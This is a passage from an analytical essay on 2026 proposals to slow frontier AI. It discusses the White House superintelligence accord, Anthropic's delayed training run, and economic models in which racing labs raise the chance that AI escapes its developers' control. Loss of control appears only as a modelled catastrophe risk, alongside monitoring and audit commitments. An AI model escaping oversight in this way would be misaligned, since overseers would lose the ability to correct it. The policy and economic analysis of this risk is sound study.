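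Sacks's stronger argument is that a broad antitrust waiver could let large companies coordinate on matters unrelated to safety. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies also worry that a waiver could strengthen the largest AI companies. A narrow waiver could reduce both problems by permitting only agreements that a government agency has approved, such as a minimum testing period, and continuing to forbid any discussion of prices or customers.

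### Burry and the benefit to incumbents

Michael Burry, who had bet against Nvidia the year before, argued that a slowdown would benefit the companies already in the lead and add to the hype about AI. If everyone slowed down in September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI would keep their lead, and Gary Tan of Allspring Global Investments doubted that the rest of the industry would accept "the current pecking order".

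The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that expensive rules would stop new companies from catching up. It also questions the evaluators' independence, saying that Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, has partly funded METR. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, which gives Accenture an obvious reason not to upset Anthropic. But METR publicly criticized Anthropic's risk report in October, which is evidence that an evaluator can still be blunt.

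The effect on competition depends on who has to slow down. If the rules covered only the most capable models, smaller labs could keep improving theirs. They would catch up faster than they do now, because copying an existing capability costs less every year, and the leaders would lose part of their advantage. If the rules imposed the same costs on every developer, Burry and The American Conservative would have a much stronger case.

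The charge of hype is harder to judge. A company that tells investors its product may become powerful enough to endanger the world is also telling them that it may become very valuable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf thinks that Amodei may be sincere but that nobody should rely on the industry to restrain itself. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the listing. Amodei could answer that Anthropic needed the money for compute it had already agreed to buy.

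### Trump's refusal and the White House accord

President Trump rejected the proposal on 14 September. He said the United States could not slow down and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and intelligent president. He also called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express. The economist George Stigler argued in the 1970s that industries often obtain regulation because it protects them.

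Others in Washington were divided. Vice President Vance warned that AI companies' requests for regulation might be a "Trojan horse", while House Speaker Mike Johnson supported guardrails. In Beijing, a foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Amodei had made cooperation with China less likely by also asking for tighter limits on its access to chips. He wants those limits to keep China from overtaking the United States while American labs slow down.

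Two weeks later Trump did support some voluntary safeguards. On 29 September he announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang signed. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists four commitments for each company:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and prevent them from hacking systems unintentionally
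- have an internal team check that these controls work
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too
- have an independent committee of the board oversee the process

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord contains no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies may improve their models. The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* reports that Trump called it "morally" binding and, when a reporter asked why the rules were not tougher, replied that the chief executives "love" America.

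The accord is closest to Amodei's first step but weaker. Its "independent external auditor" could be a firm that visits once a year and sees only what the lab chooses to show it, whereas Amodei wants evaluators who work inside the lab all the time. Neither arrangement includes penalties. Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but Karpf argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that those supervisors are effective because the government can penalise the bank.

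The companies' investors gave up very little when the companies signed the accord. It does not restrict how many chips a lab may buy, so Huang could sign without giving up any sales, even though he had dismissed the idea of an existential threat in July. The accord may still matter later, because the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. That would make it awkward for them to call a similar law unworkable.

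### Anthropic's delayed training run

In the second part of his essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the work was not ready. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

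Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, instead estimated how much the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Its median estimate was two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Such a small effect is plausible because rival labs keep working and Anthropic can continue smaller experiments while it waits.

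Outsiders also can't easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knows the original start date and decides when the safety work is sufficient. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. It adds that the products that brought in revenue were not late: Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the first essay, and two more models ten days before the listing.

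Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. This is weak evidence that investors approved, because a widely followed stock index was adding Anthropic that day and funds that track it had to buy the shares. But the rise doesn't suggest that investors saw the six-week delay as a serious problem. They had not objected to the delay earlier either, since they placed huge orders for the shares after the prospectus disclosed it.

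In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with sometimes accepting short-term losses to do the right thing. But he objects to its strategy of staying at the frontier to set an example of safe practice, because this also pushes other labs to race towards superintelligence. A six-week delay does not change that strategy.

The other new measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use the model for research that makes future models more capable, though it may use the model for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require all frontier labs to wait 60 to 90 days, with a qualified agency able to extend the period. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from accelerating.

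Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objected that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never addresses how to align the officials who would control the delay. An agency that could extend the delay indefinitely would have great power over the labs, but Congress could limit that power by requiring the agency to publish its reasons, setting a maximum extension and allowing appeals to a court.

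Suppose a new model lets a lab do research 1.5 times as fast as the old one. In a 14-day wait, the lab would do work that would have taken about nine days with the new model, so it would lose about five days. With a 90-day wait it would lose 30 days. If the new model made research five times as fast, the losses would be about 11 and 72 days. The rule would therefore slow labs most when self-improvement was fastest, which is when Amodei thinks people most need time to study a new model. A 14-day wait at one company costs its investors little for now, but if the lab also held back the model's release, a 90-day wait would use up half the period in which a new model earns most of its revenue.

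## An economic model of labs competing for leadership

A lab that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, while everyone shares the benefit of the lower risk. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this problem in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The paper compares three racing labs with the same labs under a common rule on how much compute they use to make their models more capable. In Gan's model, the racing labs take 18 months to get through the most dangerous stretch of AI development, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months, and the chance is about 6%.

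Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of competition so that racing labs would match them. The model's own results are the figures for other situations, such as the common rule, and none of these figures are forecasts.

### How capability and danger grow

The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab's compute doubles every six months. At full speed, a lab uses 50% of its compute for capability research (training stronger models), 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers.

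Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 at this speed:

speed of progress = φ(F) × √(xK)

K is the lab's total compute and x is the share it puts into capability research. Because of the square root, a lab needs four times as much research compute to go twice as fast. φ(F) is the help that AI gives researchers. It is ten times as large at the end as at the start, so progress accelerates. At full speed, the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half takes about 3.

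Adding up this progress gives the number of months, T, that a lab needs:

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x)

At a research share of 50%, the right-hand side is 2.83 and T is 18 months. If the lab halves its share to 25%, the right-hand side rises to 3.59 and T to 22.1 months. The increase in T is only about four months because of the square root and because the lab's compute keeps growing in the meantime.

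The danger in the model is that AI pursues goals its developers did not intend and escapes their control. The hazard is the monthly rate at which this happens, given that it has not happened yet:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the danger of using a model of a given capability, which adds up month by month. The term with k(F) is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. S is safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the usual 5% share cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been.

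The cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard summed over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For the racing labs, H is 1.39, so the probability is 75%.

Slowing down lets labs reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also exposes them to the danger at that level for more months. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge usually outweighs the longer exposure. If safety research taught the labs nothing, delay would only add danger, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

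### Why each lab goes faster than the group would choose

At the end of the takeoff period one lab wins a commercial prize, and arriving early improves a lab's chances. A lab that arrives a year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three arrive together. Each lab also keeps a business of its own whether or not it wins. But a catastrophe at any lab destroys all three labs' stakes. Each lab chooses its research share to maximise:

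chance of no catastrophe × discount for waiting × (own business + prize × chance of winning)

Gan calls the reduction in H from one more month of delay the "value of a month". When all three labs put 50% of their compute into research, it is 8.25%, so H would fall by 0.0825 if they all took a month longer. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%. The labs should clearly accept the delay as a group, because it would cost them only 0.25% of their value: they would get their money a month later, but none would fall behind.

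A lab that decides alone faces a much worse trade-off. By slowing down, it removes only its own third of the hazard, or 2.75%. It loses the same 0.25% from waiting and another 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize. These losses equal the benefit, so the lab has no reason to slow down.

Two forces therefore make labs race. One is the contest for the prize. The other is the hazard externality, the part of the added risk that a lab's speed imposes on others and that the lab does not count. Together they set a hurdle, the value a month must have before racing labs will accept the delay:

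hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%). κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value (one half). For three labs the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%. Under a common rule the hurdle is only r, or 0.25%, because the labs count the whole hazard and none gets ahead.

| Situation | Hurdle | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
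|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They decide separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest alone cuts the probability by 63 points, which is 91% of the difference between racing and the common rule. But that share overstates the contest's separate effect, because the contest accounts for only 39% of the difference if Gan removes the hazard externality first. The average of the two orders is 65%. Each force strengthens the other, because a lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to everything it gains from speed.

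A rule that stretched 18 months to 69 would be hard to agree on. If a common rule could delay the labs by at most 12 months, the best one would leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

### More labs, open publication and one cautious lab

In the model, adding labs makes each one race harder, because each takes into account a smaller part of the total hazard and has more rivals to take the prize from. With two labs, each puts 11% of its compute into research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With four, the share rises to 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81%. These results assume that each lab adds less danger when there are more labs. If each lab's danger stays the same, labs may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

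In the model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance every other lab's models, so it could no longer ignore the danger to the other labs. In practice, labs usually publish late and only in part, and publication also helps foreign rivals. The model also leaves out criminals and terrorists who could use what the labs published, so this result is a weak argument for releasing dangerous AI models.

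One lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all three. If one lab cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls by 18 points to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction under the common rule. This supports Amodei's view that voluntary slowing by one company is not enough, though the reduction is still large.

### What the White House accord changes in the model

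Gan also applies the model to the September 2026 accord, which is voluntary and sets no limit on speed. The accord doesn't change what each lab gains from going faster, so the labs in the model keep racing.

The accord's audits could still lower the risk if they led labs to do more safety work. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Labs would respond to the lower danger by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, which would cancel part of the gain. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

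In this example the racing labs have no compute left for customers. They can afford this only because customers bring in no income during the model's takeoff period. Real labs need that income to pay for compute, so the model probably overstates how much they would speed up.

In a companion paper, Gan looks at a single lab that keeps its capability research on schedule and diverts compute from serving customers to safety work, especially early in the takeoff period. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, and customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during that period. Extra safety work can therefore reduce risk substantially without slowing progress, provided labs do not respond by racing harder.

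### Where the model fails to fit

Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs spend 50% of their compute on research. The model therefore can't show that real labs race because of the contest. It does show that, if the danger is as high as 75%, impatience and the hazard externality are too weak to explain such a fast race on their own.

The contest matters less when the danger is lower. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the contest explains 44% of the difference on average. The model no longer fits when the chance at full speed is below about 11.8%, because labs would then put more than half their compute into research even without a prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5–10%. Those estimates are not directly comparable, because they are not conditional on labs going through a takeoff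 period at full speed. Still, many researchers may put the risk too low for this version of the model to apply.

The fit also fails if takeoff at full speed takes less than about 13 months, because each month with a dangerous model then adds so much risk that delay is worth less. If Gan keeps competition as strong as before, labs facing a 12-month takeoff put 95% of their compute into research.

The 69-month figure depends on a lab's compute doubling every six months throughout, a roughly 2,900-fold increase. By the end, 0.06% of the lab's compute would be more than all the compute it had at the start. Chip production is growing only about 2.5-fold a year, so labs are unlikely to sustain such growth for nearly six years.

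Gan also assumes that safety research is equally productive no matter how capable AI models are. If researchers need the strongest AI models to learn the most, as Amodei argues, a very slow takeoff would reduce the risk by less than Gan's economic model implies.

Finally, the common rule is best for the labs as a group, but it may not be best for society. Counting deaths outside the industry would favour going slower still, while counting customers' gains from better models would favour going faster.

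### When competition makes labs careful

In an older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1 only once, so labs cannot respond to one another over time. The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds AI first, and its safety level is the probability that the project succeeds instead of ending in disaster.

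Suppose capability also varies from 0 to 1, and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, two teams accept a 50% chance of disaster and five accept 80%. Information often increases the danger in this model. If two teams each know their own capability, the chance rises from 50% to 67%, because a weak team knows that it can win only by taking risks. Cooperation reduces the danger. If two teams know nobody's capability but consider a rival's success only half as bad as a disaster, the chance falls from 50% to zero.

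Information has a better effect when labs can watch each other and react. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises steadily, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability exceeds it. The firms' behaviour depends on how dangerous racing is:

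- At low risk, the firms always race.
- At medium risk, they may either race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects the other to do.
- At high risk, they can pace themselves, and racing whatever happens is no longer in their interest.

In one numerical example, pacing becomes possible when a measure of risk called the effective hazard reaches 0.5, and unconditional racing stops making sense above 1.0. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds. Impatience makes pacing harder. Secrecy does too, because a firm that hides its latest models can build a lead before its rival notices.

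Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators who work inside labs could help by revealing progress earlier. The White House accord could therefore help slow the race in a way that Gan's model leaves out. But the accord does not require auditors to publish their results, which rivals would need to see in order to react.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both and examines what happens when stopping is permanent. In its model, if each firm can see immediately when the other stops and trusts it to act rationally, both stop by a certain point. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, or have little trust in each other's rationality, they may race until disaster strikes.

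*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a more pessimistic model. When the winner gains a large advantage and everyone shares the catastrophe, labs race however large the catastrophe is, unlike the firms that pace themselves when risk is high. This matters for policy because making labs more afraid would not necessarily slow them down.

Competition can also increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI developer that sells its model to several competing businesses. One example is a travel agency whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice. The agency pays for such mistakes itself, so a safer chatbot lowers its costs and helps it win business from other agencies. As a result, the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer may spend too little,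 because it receives only part of the benefit.

This is a fair point in favour of markets, and it fits Jensen Huang's argument that safer AI is a better product. But Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk. In his model a business bears the losses from its own accidents, while in Gan's a lab counts only a third of the danger it creates. Competition can therefore improve a chatbot's legal advice and also shorten the time labs spend on preventing a loss of control.

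### Where investors would enter

Gan's labs have no shareholders or lenders, but investors could affect three of the model's inputs.

The first is the size of the prize. If the prize makes up a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, racing labs use only 8% of their compute for research, and the chance of catastrophe is 49%. If it makes up three quarters, they use 95% and the chance is 81%. Investors enlarge the prize if they offer the leading lab cheaper money or stop funding labs that fall behind. A high valuation does not enlarge it by itself, because it is only a forecast of what a lab will earn.

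Investors may also be more impatient than Gan assumes. The model discounts future income at 3% a year. Suppose investors discount it at 20% instead, or about 1.67% a month. The racing hurdle rises from 8.25% to 12.5%, enough to push three labs to the 95% limit. Even a common rule would then be less cautious, accepting a chance of catastrophe somewhere between 12% and 33% instead of 6%. (An investor who demands a 20% return is partly asking for compensation for the risk of failure, which the model counts separately, so this example overstates the effect.)

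Investors help pay for the growth of compute, which the model takes as given. If spending stopped growing at the start of the takeoff period, compute would grow only as fast as chips improve, about 1.49-fold a year. With half its compute still in research, a lab would then need about 25 months instead of 18. That delay is longer than the one halving its research share would cause.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that giving every firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner. More resources do not always make AI more dangerous, because firms can spend some of them on safety. Whether the risk rises or falls depends on the size of the market. In a large enough market, firms race even though they expect to lose from succeeding.

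### An investor who can lose only the stake

Suppose a venture fund's stake in a lab will be worth $2 billion if the lab develops AI carefully, and $3 billion if the lab hurries and nothing goes wrong. But hurrying also brings a 10% chance of a catastrophe that destroys the lab and does $10 trillion of damage to everyone else.

The fund's expected value from hurrying is 90% of $3 billion, or $2.7 billion, which is $0.7 billion more than from being careful. The expected damage to other people is $1 trillion. The fund would favour hurrying as long as the chance of catastrophe stayed below one third, whether the damage were $10 billion or $100 trillion.

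Lawsuits would not change this much, because shareholders are not normally liable for more than they invested. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that companies also take too little care when they expect the government to rescue them. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, which would benefit if labs had to buy cover.) If a rescue left the fund's stake worth $1 billion after a catastrophe, the fund would favour hurrying unless the chance of catastrophe exceeded 50%.

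Investors with broad holdings have much more to lose. A pension fund might have supplied a tenth of the venture fund's money and own $100 billion of other assets, which would lose 5% of their value in the catastrophe. If the lab hurries, the pension fund gains $70 million on its part of the stake but expects to lose $500 million on its other assets.

| Who bears what | Hurrying pays if the chance of catastrophe is below |
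|---|---|
| The venture fund, which can lose only its stake | 33% |
| The pension fund, with a tenth of the stake and $100 billion of other assets | 1.9% |
| An owner who had to pay for all the damage | 0.01% |

The pension fund is far more cautious than the venture fund, but still much less cautious than someone who had to pay for everything.

An investor with equal stakes in all three of Gan's labs would have a strong financial reason to want the common rule, because it would gain equally whichever lab won the prize. Allowing for the risk and the wait, its holdings would be worth 24% of their final value if the labs raced and 79% under the rule. If the chance of catastrophe from racing were 25%, the figures would be 72% and 85%. In practice, investors rarely hold equal stakes in every leading lab, and an owner who tried to make competing labs slow down together could run into antitrust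 law.

Investors would also be victims of a catastrophe that threatened everyone. A fund manager who believed in the 10% risk would be unlikely to accept a 10% chance of dying to make a stake worth 35% more. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing is easier to sustain if firms take any of the harm to society into account. But investors who think the risk is zero, as Andreessen does, don't have this reason for caution.

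Even a worried investor may keep buying shares, because one investor's money barely changes the danger. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models investors who consider how much they would lose in a shared disaster but treat its probability as fixed. Together, they can invest so much that a small coordinated cut would leave people better off. The result can reverse when there are two industries, because more AI in one can encourage AI agents in the other to do more useful work. But where the main result holds, an investor can, without contradiction, own shares in a lab and support a rule that slows all labs.
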